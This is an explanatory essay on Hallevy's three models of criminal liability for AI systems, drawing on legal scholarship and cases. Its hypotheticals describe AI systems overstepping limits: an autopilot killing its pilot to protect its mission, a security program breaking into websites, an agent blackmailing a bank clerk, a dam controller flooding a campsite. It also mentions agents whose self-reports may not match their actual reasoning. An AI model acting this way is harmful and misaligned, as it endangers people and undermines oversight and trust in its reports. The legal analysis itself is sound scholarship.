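# Hallevy's three models of criminal liability for AI systems

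## What problem did Hallevy set out to solve, and what does criminal law require?

Criminal law decides who deserves punishment for conduct that a society forbids. Its defendants are usually human beings, though many countries also prosecute companies. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Gabriel Hallevy, who teaches criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, asked whether AI systems could be defendants too. By an "AI entity" he means any AI system, whether software or a robot. He proposed three models for deciding who is guilty when such a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In the first, a person used the system as a tool. In the second, a person failed to foresee what the system would do. In the third, the system itself is the offender. Most of the debate since has been about the third model.

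### The factory death of 1981

Hallevy begins the article with a death in a Japanese motorcycle factory. In his telling, a robot wrongly classed a worker as "a threat to its mission" and calculated that the most efficient way to remove him was to push him into a machine running next to it. The robot did so with its hydraulic arm, killing him instantly, and resumed its task. Hallevy asks who is liable for the killing.

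The man was Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old repairman, and Japanese safety specialists describe his death differently. Fujimori (藤森), in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the Special Regulation of Industrial Robots"), a study funded by Japan's labour ministry, reports that Urada was servicing faulty equipment beside the robot when its arm pressed into his back and ruptured his internal organs. Fujimori treats the case as typical of a common kind of accident, in which a worker steps within reach of a stopped robot to fix something and the robot restarts normally with the worker still there.

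Honda (2022), in *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics*, relies partly on press reports from 1981 and places the accident on 4 July at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi. In Honda's account, Urada climbed over a fence marked "Entry Forbidden" and accidentally pressed the start button. Opening the fence would have cut the power.

The account closest in time to Urada's death may be in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a paper written for the labour ministry's research institute. (FTA is fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to its causes.) It describes a worker who switched off the link between a shaving machine and its robot, made an adjustment by hand, and switched the link on again. The robot's arm, which had been idle behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine. The paper gives no name,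 date or factory, but the details fit Urada's death well.

The accounts leave some doubt about whether Urada hit a switch by mistake or as the last step of the repair. None of them describes a robot that recognised a person, let alone a threat. VentureBeat's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (2017) still repeated Hallevy's version as fact and named Urada.

The discrepancy matters because of what a prosecutor has to prove. In Hallevy's account, the robot has a belief about the worker and a purpose in pushing him, which is most of what a murder charge requires. In the Japanese accounts, the robot started moving because someone closed a switch, so any question of guilt would concern people, such as whoever designed the fence or trained the repair staff. The official response also focused on people. Japan had no safety rules specific to industrial robots before Urada died. In 1983, Fujimori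 writes, the government added four provisions to its workplace safety regulations, which required employers, among other things, to fence off running robots and stop them for repairs. The International Labour Organization cited the death in 1985 and attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

Hallevy's opening case is therefore a poor example of his own problem. This does not refute his argument, which concerns the kind of machine he describes, whether or not the one in Akashi in 1981 was of that kind. A better example is the prediction by Kawaguchi and colleagues, at the end of their study, that people would become wholly unable to anticipate robots' movements as robots gained intelligence.

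### What an offence consists of

A criminal offence normally has a mental part and an external part, which lawyers call the *actus reus*. The *actus reus* covers conduct (an act, or a failure to act where there was a duty), the circumstances that make the conduct criminal and, for some offences, a result. For homicide, someone must do something that causes a human being's death. Hallevy (2015) uses the same division in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, grouping causation with results.

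The mental part, the *mens rea*, comes in grades. Suppose an engineer disconnects the device that cuts a robot's power when the fence opens, and the robot kills a worker. An engineer who wanted the worker dead acted with intent. One who only wanted to save time, but was practically certain that the robot would hit somebody, acted with knowledge. One who saw a serious risk and took it anyway was reckless. One who never thought about the danger, although a reasonable engineer would have, was negligent. The same death can be murder, a lesser homicide or no crime, depending on which of these the prosecutor can prove and what the local statute requires.

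Some lawyers doubt that negligence is a mental state at all, because a negligent person is by definition unaware of the risk. Hallevy counts it as a form of fault. He groups the higher grades of fault under general intent, which he divides into cognition (what the offender is aware of) and volition (what the offender wants).

A prosecutor can prove a strict liability offence without showing intent or knowledge. Speeding is a strict liability offence in many places, so a driver who honestly misread the speedometer is still guilty. Hallevy separates these offences from those of general intent and negligence, and asks whether an AI system could be liable in each of the three categories. This separation is sensible because whether a machine can be guilty depends on the offence. An AI system that could never meet the mental requirements of murder might still meet every requirement of a speeding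 law.

For offences that do require a mental element, the external element alone is never enough. Hallevy's example is a parrot that repeats a libel word for word. Libel is still a crime in many countries, and the words may harm the victim as much as if a person had spoken them, but the parrot commits no offence because it cannot form the mental element. If anyone is guilty, it is probably the person who taught the parrot the words.

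Someone who stabs a person with a screwdriver supplies both parts of the offence, the act and the intent. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, a companion article to the one that opens with the factory death, Hallevy remarks that robots used as mere tools did not really differ from screwdrivers, cars or telephones. An AI system that chooses its own steps can separate the act from the intent. The system makes the transfer or moves the arm, but the people behind it may not have intended this or known it was possible. A court then has an actus reus with no matching mens rea in any human being. Hallevy attributes much of the public's fear of intelligent robots to the belief that they fall outside the law, especially criminal law.

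Hallevy had a precedent for convicting a defendant without a body or a brain. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad company whose employees had arranged illegal rebates for sugar shippers. The company objected that a fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Court saw no good reason why a company that profits from its agents' dealings should escape punishment for them, and it treated the agents' knowledge and intent as the company's own. Hallevy uses this history to argue that criminal law has already expanded beyond human beings once. However, courts attribute to a company the intent of people who work for it, and there may be no person whose intent they could attribute to an AI system acting on its own.

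### The three models

The perpetration-via-another model is meant for a programmer or user who deliberately commits an offence through an AI system. It treats the human as the offender and the system as an innocent agent, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal.

The natural-probable-consequence model, meant for an offence that nobody planned, makes the programmer or user liable if they should have foreseen what the system did.

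The direct liability model treats an AI system as an offender in its own right if the system meets every element of an offence, both external and mental.

Hallevy (2019), in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, describes all three models as available "within the current definitions of criminal law". He presents them as applications of rules that courts already use for people who act through others, people who set events in motion, and offenders generally. On this view, a court could use even the direct liability model without waiting for a legislature to write a criminal code for robots.

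### From the articles of 2010 to a conditional claim

Sam Lehman-Wilzig wrote about criminal machines before Hallevy did. His *Frankenstein unbound* appeared in the journal *Futures* in December 1981, the month Japanese officials made Urada's death public. It sorted harmful behaviour by AI into four types and reviewed existing legal categories that might serve as a basis for future law. Hallevy added a worked-out scheme in the terms of criminal law, treating each grade of fault separately, and developed it over several publications.

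Hallevy published three articles in 2010, two in American journals at Akron and Syracuse and the third, "Virtual Criminal Responsibility", in the Australian *Original Law Review*. The book *When Robots Kill* followed in 2013. Its preface, which VentureBeat quotes, presents the book as a comprehensive and general theory covering the manufacturer, the programmer, the user and the machine. Two years later Hallevy described it more modestly, as a first generalisation limited to physical robots and homicide. The book also left out derivative liability, which an accomplice bears for taking part in someone else's crime.

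The 2015 book removes all three restrictions. It covers every type of advanced AI system, including planned ones, and every type of offence, and it allows that an AI system can be a perpetrator, an accomplice or a mere instrument. The 2019 paper restates the models and explains how they work together, in sixteen pages.

By 2015 Hallevy had also named his candidate defendant *machina sapiens criminalis*. An article in Bar News, the journal of the New South Wales Bar Association, takes the name as its title and describes *machina sapiens criminalis* as a new subject of criminal law beside humans and corporations. The preface to Hallevy's 2015 book is more hesitant about putting robots on trial than the phrase might suggest. He writes that the main idea of his early articles was that criminal law should adapt to technology and not try to change it. He allows that perhaps machines should not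 be criminally liable, "at least yet", but argues that unless the basic definitions of criminal law change, their liability is an "odd consequence" that is "inevitable". He makes this point twice in two pages, and the first time he calls the consequence "odd and weird".

Hallevy's claim is conditional. The law defines each offence by its elements, and whoever meets them is guilty, so a court that wanted to acquit an AI system that met them would need a reason from outside the definition. Someone who finds the idea of a convicted robot absurd can accept this argument and conclude that the definitions need rewriting, which Hallevy allows. The claim also does not depend on punishment doing any good. Scholten (2019), in *The Robo-Criminal*, instead asks how punishing robots could best protect the values of criminal law. Hallevy's claim would hold even if punishing robots could not protect those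 values at all.

Still, Hallevy does not seem to expect legislators to take the way out. His 2015 book has a chapter of more than forty pages on punishment, which partly covers how courts might impose specific penalties on AI technology. Giannini's survey of the scholarly debate, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, places Hallevy among the "Expansionists" and labels him the AI "Believer". The label fits the book's later chapters fairly well, but it misses the reservation in the preface, where Hallevy calls his own conclusion odd and declines to say that it is desirable.

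"Inevitable" is still too strong, because the conditional needs two further premises. The first is that software can know or intend something in the legal sense, which Hallevy devotes much of the book to defending. The second is that the wording of criminal statutes covers AI systems. These statutes typically apply to "whoever" or "any person" who does the forbidden thing, and such words cover companies because legislators and judges extended them. If a court refused to read "person" as including an AI system, the system would not be liable, even though the basic definitions of criminal law would be unchanged.

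## When is a person guilty of what an AI system did?

Hallevy set out his three models of criminal liability in a 2010 article on AI entities, which Müslüm Fincan translated into Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). In two of the models, the defendant is a human being, so the question of whether a machine can be a "person" under a criminal statute does not arise. These two models differ in the mental state of the programmer or user.

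### The AI system as an innocent agent

The rule about innocent agents applies to adults as well as to small children sent to steal. If a doctor puts poison in a syringe and hands it to a nurse, who unknowingly gives the fatal injection, the doctor is the murderer.

In the perpetration-via-another model, Hallevy puts the AI system in the place of the nurse. In one of his examples, a programmer writes software that makes a robot burn down a factory at night, when nobody is there. In another, a servant robot is built to carry out any order from its owner, who orders it to attack anyone who enters the house. The programmer is guilty of arson, and the owner is guilty of assault.

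Neither the programmer nor the owner performed the *actus reus*, because a robot set the fire in one case and carried out the attack in the other. Under the model, a court treats the robot's act as the person's own. The court doesn't have to attribute the mental element, because the programmer intended the fire and the owner intended the attack. The person alone has therefore committed the offence.

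Hallevy compares the robot to a burglar's screwdriver, whose "action" in forcing a window is the burglar's own, and to a dog that attacks on its owner's command. He grants that a screwdriver cannot carry out orders, a dog can carry out only simple ones, and an AI system can carry out complicated ones, but under this model the difference has no legal effect.

If an AI system is like a screwdriver, though, the rule about innocent agents, such as children and nurses, may not be needed. In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a study mainly of German law, Kızılırmak (2025) argues that the rule does not fit AI systems because they have no will, their movements are not acts in the criminal law sense, and the "other" through whom someone commits an offence must be human. The Turkish penal code likewise refers to a person who "uses another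 as an instrument". Kızılırmak would apply the rule only where a manufacturer builds an AI system and gets another person to commit a crime with it, in which case that person would be the innocent agent.

This objection probably changes how the person's liability is classified, but not whether they are guilty. Someone who uses a robot to burn down a factory can be guilty without any intermediary, just as if they had used a timer and a can of petrol. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) write in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that a programmer who knowingly makes a robot harm somebody has used a tool, regardless of the robot's artificial intelligence. The US federal statute that Kızılırmak cites is also looser than the Turkish one. It applies to whoever wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or another did it directly, and these words do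 not clearly require a human intermediary.

Hallevy limits the model to old systems without advanced capabilities and modern systems whose advanced capabilities the offender does not use. He says the model does not suit a system that decides to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience, one that commits an offence its software was not designed to commit, or one that is only a "semi-innocent" agent.

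The restriction on advanced capabilities seems to me the weakest part of the model, and the law of innocent agency does not require it.

The nurse with the poisoned syringe is a trained professional, but her skill does not excuse the doctor. Similarly, suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent to empty a pensioner's bank account and lets it work out how. Even if the agent uses every capability it has, the fraudster still intended the theft and set it in motion. Hallevy's other boundary, which excludes offences that nobody designed the system to commit, is sounder. If the agent blackmails a bank clerk to get a password, and this never occurred to the fraudster, nobody intended the blackmail.

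### Offences that nobody planned

The natural-probable-consequence model applies to cases like the blackmail. Hallevy assumes that the programmers or users are closely involved in the system's daily work but learn of the offence only after it happens. He distinguishes people who were only careless from people who were already committing a different crime.

Hallevy's example of carelessness is an automatic pilot programmed to protect the mission. The human pilot switches it on, sees a storm ahead and tries to return to base. The software classes the attempt as a threat to the mission and acts to remove it, perhaps by cutting off the pilot's air supply or firing the ejection seat, and the pilot dies. The programmer did not intend to kill anyone, but did not prohibit the software from taking human life. Hallevy would convict the programmer of negligent homicide, if the legal system has that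 offence, but of nothing more serious.

That proviso means many careless programmers are not guilty. Hallevy also describes a security program that, a few days after activation, starts entering websites it has classed as dangerous and destroying the software it finds there, having determined that this is the best way to detect threats. Hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge. If a country has no offence of negligent hacking, the programmer is not guilty, even if the break-ins were easily foreseeable.

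The outcome is much harsher for someone who planned a crime. Hallevy imagines a programmer who sends an AI system to rob a bank. The programmer did not program it to kill, but it kills a person who resists. He considers negligence too mild a charge for such a dangerous plan. The programmer is guilty of the robbery and of manslaughter or murder, even though those killing offences normally require proof of a more culpable state of mind about the death.

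Hallevy's 2015 book appears to drop the careless programmer from the probable consequence model. Giannini quotes him as writing that the model is "meant to deal with unplanned developments of a planned delinquent event". Giannini and Kızılırmak both cite the 2010 article for the same restriction, but that article includes negligence as one of the model's two kinds of case. The book also departs from the restriction in an example where a medical system that learns from past cases misdiagnoses a patient and causes the patient's death. Nobody planned a crime, yet Hallevy writes that probable consequence liability "may be relevant" to the programmer. He may have intended different rules for different offences, since the book treats combined liability separately for general intent, negligence and strict liability.

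### The accomplice rule behind the model

Hallevy takes the model from a US rule about accomplices. Under this rule, someone who helps with one crime is also guilty of a further crime that a partner commits, if it was a natural and probable consequence of the plan. In *State v. Linscott* (1987), one of the cases he cites, Linscott joined a plan to rob a cocaine dealer, and his companion fired a shotgun through the window and killed the man. Although the trial judge found that Linscott had not intended the death, Maine's highest court upheld his murder conviction because the killing was a foreseeable consequence of the robbery.

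Even in 2010, the rule was less widely accepted in court decisions and statutes than Hallevy says. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, had declined to adopt it because it can convict an accomplice who was only negligent, even when convicting the principal requires more than negligence. Hallevy cites a 1998 Nevada decision in support, but Nevada's Supreme Court abandoned the rule for crimes of specific intent in *Sharma v. State* (2002). The District of Columbia's highest court rejected it for premeditated murder in 2006. Hallevy also cites California, which has since abolished the rule for murder by statute. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar English rule based on foresight.

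The autopilot case has no connection with this rule. The programmer helped nobody commit a crime, so there is no planned offence from which another could follow. The programmer would be guilty under the ordinary law of negligent homicide, which applies equally to a careless crane operator. Hallevy more or less concedes this when he writes that there is no reason not to hold such a programmer liable for a negligence offence where one exists. His wording of the test is also inconsistent. He first says programmers must "know" that the offence is a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, but a few lines later he says it is enough that a reasonable person would have known. Only the later wording describes negligence, because someone who knows that a death will probably follow is at least reckless.

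Kızılırmak goes further and finds little new in the model even where the programmer planned a crime, because he thinks it corresponds to existing doctrines on crimes with aggravated consequences and on accomplices who exceed the plan. He is right that the outcomes are familiar, but applying those doctrines to the bank robbery raises a problem that does not arise when everyone involved is human. An accomplice shares guilt for a crime that somebody else committed. Linscott was guilty of murder because his companion had committed one. If the robot in the bank cannot have a guilty mind, it has caused a death but has not committed murder, so the programmer cannot be an accomplice to murder.

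Hallevy holds that the robot is not liable if it was an innocent agent, and is liable alongside the programmer if it was more than that. He applies the model to the programmer in both cases. But the accomplice rule supports this only when the robot is itself guilty, so this part of a model about human guilt depends on the most disputed claim in his scheme, that a robot can be guilty. He justifies the severity by the danger of people banding together to commit crimes, which is a poor fit for one person and a machine.

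A prosecutor would have two easier ways to prosecute the same programmer, neither of which requires deciding what the robot's mental state was. Sending a machine to rob a bank without any safeguard against killing is probably reckless, which can support a manslaughter charge and, in some places, a murder charge. Many US states also have a felony murder rule, under which a robber can be guilty of murder for a death caused during the robbery, even by accident. If the robot is treated as a mere tool, the programmer caused the death.

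### How much must a person foresee?

If the model relies mostly on ordinary negligence, the limits of negligence matter more than the model's name. Under the German test, as Gless and colleagues describe it, a person is criminally negligent if the harm is attributable to them, they could have foreseen it, and they failed to take the care needed to avert it. Foreseeability is hard to judge when a machine keeps learning after its release. The people who build or use a self-driving car cannot predict everything it will do, but they know it will sometimes do something unexpected.

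Two opposite conclusions seem to follow. One is that these people are never guilty, because the machine acted on its own. The other is that they are always guilty, because they could foresee that it would eventually harm somebody. The second conclusion amounts to strict liability under the name of negligence.

Gless and colleagues reject the first conclusion with the example of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills people, the manager cannot plead that tigers are wild and beyond anyone's control, because that is why the manager had a duty to keep the cage shut. An essay from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, suggests a more careful defence. Courts could view what a system learned after its release as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the original actor from liability. For example, if a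 careless driver injures a man who then dies in hospital because an arsonist sets fire to the building, German courts would not normally attribute the death to the driver. Perhaps what a self-driving car learns after its release is a similar intervening event.

Gless and colleagues give two reasons for not applying this defence in every case. A sudden swerve may look like the car's own decision when bad programming caused it. And as long as nobody can convict the car, acquitting the people behind it would leave nobody responsible. The first reason is good, but it only justifies an investigation. The second is weaker. Kızılırmak points out that criminal law holds people liable because they are culpable and meet the elements of an offence, not merely because someone else is exempt.

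Still, Gless and colleagues do not want to convict everyone who releases a learning machine. They note that 3,377 people died in road accidents in Germany in 2014, mostly through human error. If self-driving cars reduced that number, threatening people with punishment however careful they were would drive a useful product off the market. They propose limiting the duty of care for at least some robots. Operators, by which they mean producers, programmers and owners, would have to use the best available knowledge and technology to build, program, test and monitor the machine. Producers would have to follow up reports of harm at once, and stop selling a car if they could neither explain nor fix its malfunctions.

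An operator who did all this would not be guilty of the harm that remained. Society would have accepted the risk of that harm, much as it accepts that a falling tree may hit someone walking in a forest. The standard would be stricter for toys than for cars, because toys bring less benefit. In 2016 Gless and colleagues did not think the public had yet accepted robots as an ordinary risk, so their limit is a policy proposal, not a description of German or US law.

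The proposal would not protect Hallevy's autopilot programmer from liability, because a competent designer would have thought to stop the software from killing the pilot. It would help the maker of a well-tested system that learned something nobody had reason to expect. Hallevy's own test may reach a similar result, since it requires that the programmer should have known the *specific* offence was probable. A vague awareness that learning systems sometimes go wrong would not be enough.

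### Many programmers, hardware makers and strangers

Hallevy's examples usually have one programmer, one user and one robot. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) offers a more realistic case. A technology magnate called Chuks owns a company that employs 2,000 programmers around the world. They program a self-driving car, and the company orders the hardware from a cheap manufacturer with a history of violating safety requirements. The car accidentally kills an elderly widow, Mrs Jude.

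Chuks may count as the head programmer, but it is hard to say what he contributed to the relevant part of the software, and tracing every line of code to its author would be an enormous job. Giannini reports that Kim (2017) had already raised this objection in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, and quotes the paper as calling the job "monumental".

It is a serious problem of proof, though it affects any theory that looks for a guilty individual. It matters little for deliberate crime, where prosecutors need only find the person who planned it. For negligence, they can look for whoever had the duty to prevent the harm. Gless and colleagues cite the German leather spray case of 1990 as the leading decision on criminal product liability. In that case, the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of company managers who had failed to recall a spray that was making customers ill. The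 court did not need to know which ingredient made them ill, let alone who had chosen it. A prosecutor in Mrs Jude's case could similarly ask who approved the car for sale and who read the accident reports.

Kızılırmak discusses an incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student who wanted help with homework, "Please die." The cause could have been the training data, weak safeguards or gaps in testing, and he thinks it is nearly impossible to attribute the answer to any individual's conduct. He contrasts this with the insults and threats that the chatbot Grok produced over several days in July 2025. Their main cause was reportedly a newly added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, so an investigator could at least try to find out who added it.

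Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam also object that the hardware manufacturer would escape liability under all three models. This is a fair criticism of the 2010 article, which considers only programmers and users as human defendants. The gap is easy to fix, and Hallevy lists manufacturers among the possible defendants in the preface to his 2015 book. A company that fits bad brakes can be negligent whether a person or a computer operates them. But to convict the manufacturer, the prosecutor would have to show that a defect in the hardware contributed to Mrs Jude's death. A history of skimping on safety would not be enough.

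Open-source code is the hardest of these problems, because anyone may change it and pass it on. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam note the advantage that outsiders can review it. A stranger who alters a program so that it will commit a crime is the programmer in Hallevy's perpetration-via-another model. If the stranger is only careless, the question is how far the original developer should have anticipated that carelessness. Kızılırmak doubts that developers could supervise every later modification, and warns that a duty to do so might discourage people from adapting AI systems at all. Criminal law could still require less, such as that developers fix or warn about dangers they know of. But a developer who has published the code cannot recall every copy, so the duty to recall, which the leather spray managers were convicted of breaching, would be of limited use here.

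## Can the AI system itself be guilty, and could it be punished?

Hallevy's direct liability model makes the AI system the defendant. In the 2010 article, Hallevy supports it with an argument that has two premises:

1. Whoever or whatever meets every element of an offence, external and mental, is guilty of it, unless a defence applies.
2. An AI system can meet every element of some offences.

Hallevy argues that an AI system is guilty of an offense if it meets the offense's conduct and mental elements, whether or not any human is also guilty. He requires nothing else. A machine's lack of creativity doesn't matter, because a person with no creativity can still be a thief.

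### Acts without a will

Hallevy thinks the external element is easy to meet. An AI system that swings its hydraulic arm into a bystander meets the external element of assault. An omission meets it even more easily, since a machine under a duty to act can breach that duty by doing nothing. Giannini reports that Hallevy's only test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the system's conduct.

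Many theorists hold that an act must also express a will. On this view, a man whose arm jerks during an epileptic seizure and breaks someone's nose has not acted. In the 2015 book, Hallevy dismisses this idea as a "mongrel requirement" and counts any outward physical performance as an act. Giannini, who quotes the passage, points out that Hallevy's view is far from the dominant theory in Western criminal law. She cites Keiler, who holds that conduct matters to criminal law only if it is within a person's control and reflects that person as a rational agent.

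Under Hallevy's account, a court could still acquit the man with epilepsy, because loss of control is a possible defence. In effect, Hallevy leaves the will out of the definition of an act and considers it only as part of a defence.

Whether an AI system can act in the criminal-law sense depends on how a country defines an act. Gless and colleagues distinguish a "thin" definition, under which an act is any physical movement that another agent has not conclusively determined, from a "thick" one, which also requires the ability to set one's own goals. They describe a self-driving car that does not stop at a junction because it has concluded, from what it has learned, that it has the right of way. The car worked out that step, but somebody else chose the destination, so a court could find that the car acted under the thin definition but not under the thick one. In a country that uses the thick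 definition, the direct liability model would therefore require a change to the basic definitions of criminal law, although Hallevy says it requires none.

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are programs that take an instruction in ordinary language and carry out a long series of steps to fulfil it. They choose far more of their own steps than that car did, so they fit the thin definition better. But users and developers still set their goals, so the thick definition excludes them, as it did the car.

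### Knowledge, intent and negligence

Hallevy breaks knowledge into two stages. A system takes in factual data through its senses, then forms a general picture from the data and uses that picture. His example is a robot guard that detects a movement, asks "Who is there?", and compares the stranger's face, voice and answer with the people in its memory. A human guard does much the same but can fall asleep. Hallevy concludes that AI systems meet the awareness requirement better than people do.

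In 2010, Hallevy equated intent with having a goal, so a machine programmed to pursue a goal would intend it. He argues more carefully in his 2015 book that awareness concerns facts, while intent concerns the future and may be unrealistic. A person can intend to become an elephant, for example, but cannot be aware of being one. He therefore relies on a presumption that an offender who acts knowingly and foresees a result as very probable intended that result. A chess program can calculate that a move will very probably win and choose it for that reason. By the same reasoning, a system that calculates that its conduct will very probably kill someone, and goes ahead, intends the death.

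The presumption cannot show that a machine is capable of intent. Courts use it to decide whether a human defendant, who everybody agrees can intend things, intended a particular result, but the dispute about machines is whether they can intend anything. Suppose a control program at a dam calculates that opening a gate will very probably flood a campsite, and opens it because its designers told it only to protect the dam. Under the presumption, the program intended the flood, whether or not anything in it resembles wanting. Someone who thinks that intending a result is simply choosing an action in light of its predicted effects will accept this. Hallevy needs that theory of intention, which the presumption does not supply because it is only a rule of evidence.

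For negligence, Hallevy would have a court ask, with a computer scientist's help, whether the system was unaware of the relevant fact, whether it is generally capable of being aware of such facts, and whether a reasonable person could have been aware of this one. He applies this test to a medical system whose misdiagnosis leads to a patient's death. If the system failed to register an allergy in the patient's file, although it can read such files and a reasonable doctor would have noticed the allergy, it would be guilty of negligent homicide.

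The reasonable person standard fits machines badly. A diagnostic system may find tumours that no doctor could see and miss a fracture that any student would spot. By the human standard, missing the fracture is negligent, but missing such tumours never could be, even if every rival system would have found them. Gless and colleagues argue more generally that standards of due care suit human beings and do not simply transfer to robots.

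Strict liability offences seem to be the easiest way to convict a machine. Applying Hallevy's scheme to speeding in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2016), John Kingston suggested that if a self-driving car broke the speed limit, the law might well hold the AI program driving it criminally liable. But in *Can Androids Plead Automatism?* (2015), a review of Hallevy's *When Robots Kill*, Charney says that even strict liability offences require an offender capable of awareness. An ordinary cruise control that a driver has set too high would therefore not be guilty of speeding, though the software of a self-driving car might be.

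It is unclear where the line between those two falls, as Charney complains. Hallevy does not clearly summarise the minimum capabilities that a guilty machine needs. He calls the systems that qualify "strong AI" and leaves readers to piece together what that means. Charney also objects that Hallevy writes as though his framework applied to the technology of the day, and credits existing robots with abilities they lacked. The 2010 article supports this objection. Hallevy writes there that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden, citing a 2008 paper on a simulator for controlling wheeled robots.

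AI systems now have most of the abilities that critics said they lacked. An AI agent in 2026 can read a contract, predict what will happen if a client breaks it, and explain which law a plan would violate. If knowledge means forming a picture from data and using it, such an agent knows a great deal. It may also write out a plan before acting, which is better evidence of purpose than anything in Hallevy's examples. However, the written plan may not match the process that produced the action.

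The threshold is still missing despite progress in AI. Hallevy published the three models again in a 2024 chapter, but apart from his own books, the newest work on AI in its reference list dates from 2006.

### Are the elements enough?

A four-year-old who deliberately takes another child's toy arguably meets the elements of theft, but no court would convict him. Hallevy anticipates the objection that an AI system could likewise meet the elements of an offence without being criminally liable. The infancy rule is partly meant to keep children out of criminal courts and deal with them elsewhere, and he asks whether any such alternative exists for AI systems. The rule's main justification is that children cannot tell right from wrong, which a prosecutor could traditionally rebut by proving that a particular child could. Hallevy's argument therefore depends on his claim that most algorithms can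 analyse what is permitted and forbidden. He also asks whether insanity could be a defence for a malfunctioning system, and compares a computer virus to intoxication.

A system can sort actions into permitted and forbidden, as a spam filter does, without understanding that anything is wrong. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2020) treat the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility as a requirement separate from the act and the mental element. They require these capacities even though, as Giannini notes, they agree with Hallevy in dropping the need for a willed movement and in using the presumption about foresight.

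Lagioia and Sartor discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a program to which a group of artists gave a weekly budget in bitcoin to spend on random items from an illegal online market. The program bought ecstasy, but it picked items at random and had no aim of buying drugs. If the artists had instead written a program that set out to buy ecstasy, that goal would be enough for Hallevy to find intent. On Lagioia and Sartor's approach, a court would still have to ask whether the program had the capacities that responsibility requires, which presumably include being able to grasp that the purchase was illegal and hold back for that reason.

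German law gives a requirement of this kind constitutional force. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice held that adults deserve blame for breaking the law because they can decide in favour of right and against wrong. Gless and colleagues conclude that robots, which complete their tasks according to their programming, are not blameworthy. Some German scholars take a less moral view of guilt and see a conviction as a way to restore public trust in a rule that the offender has called into question. This view doesn't help Hallevy much, because only someone who can take part in an argument about rules can call one into question, and Gless and colleagues think that this takes self-reflection, which robots lack.

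An AI agent in 2026 can argue about rules and describe its own earlier conduct as wrong. Gless and colleagues allowed in 2016 that people might "blame" a robot once it could recognise its actions as undesirable. Whether a written apology amounts to such recognition is as hard to settle as whether a machine can intend anything. An agent that condemns fraud in one conversation and commits it in the next can use the language of blame, but this does not show that a reproach means anything to it. The objections about blame therefore still apply, even though AI systems have become more capable.

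Hallevy's best evidence that criminal liability doesn't require a conscience is that companies can be convicted. In 2010 he saw "no substantive legal difference" between criminal liability for companies and for AI systems. Freitas, Andrade and Novais explain in *Criminal Liability of Autonomous Agents* that convicting companies met the same two objections, that they cannot act and that they cannot deserve blame. Many countries decided to convict them anyway. Portugal settled the matter by amending its Criminal Code in 2007.

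But the usual justifications for corporate guilt depend on people inside the company, as the railroad's conviction in 1909 did, and an AI system acting on its own has no such people. One English-language doctrine treats the acts and guilt of a company's leaders as the company's own. The Portuguese scholar Figueiredo Dias, whom Freitas and colleagues quote, defends corporate guilt by arguing that free beings express themselves through companies.

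Ying Hu also thinks Hallevy relies too heavily on the comparison with companies. She complains that he seems to assume that extending criminal liability to robots needs little justification because companies can be criminals, and that he never explains why we should use criminal law on robots at all. In *Robot Criminals* (2019), she nevertheless argues for a criminal code for robots, but only for those that meet three conditions. A robot's algorithms must be able to make nontrivial moral decisions, the robot must be able to communicate those decisions to people, and it must have permission to act without immediate human supervision.

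These conditions provide the kind of threshold that Charney looked for. Giannini explains that, to meet the communication condition, the robot would have to report the alternatives it had and the weight it gave to each. A current agent will readily produce such a report, but the report may not describe how the agent reached its choice.

Hu also gives the reasons for punishing a robot that she finds missing in Hallevy. Convicting a robot would express the community's disapproval when no human is at fault, and might give victims some emotional relief. It would also encourage people who were not at fault to help investigators identify those who were. All of these benefits go to people, and the first two depend on the public taking a robot's conviction seriously.

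### When one AI system programs another

Hallevy intends the three models to work together. A machine's guilt doesn't replace a human's, so a programmer cannot escape liability by blaming the robot. If one AI system programs another to commit an offence, and the second is a mere tool, the first is guilty of the offence. The perpetration-via-another model makes the programmer liable, and the direct liability model allows that programmer to be a machine.

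In a more complicated example from Giannini, system X programs system Y to break into a computer. Y does so, then intentionally uses its access to steal the victim's identity and commit a series of online frauds. Y is directly liable for its own conduct, and X is also liable for it under the natural-probable-consequence model.

This avoids the difficulty in the bank robbery case, because if Y can be guilty, there is a crime for X to share in. But this approach depends entirely on direct liability. If machines cannot be guilty, neither X nor Y is liable, and the court has to look for a person who instructed X or should have foreseen what it would do, and there may be no such person.

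### What a sentence would do to a machine

Hallevy proposes three questions for sentencing a convicted AI system: what the punishment means for a human being, how it affects an AI system, and which practical measure would have the same meaning. Execution takes away a person's life, so its equivalent is deleting the software. Prison takes away freedom, which for a medical AI system consists in taking part in operations, so the system would be taken out of use for the length of its sentence. For community service, the system would be put to work for the public.

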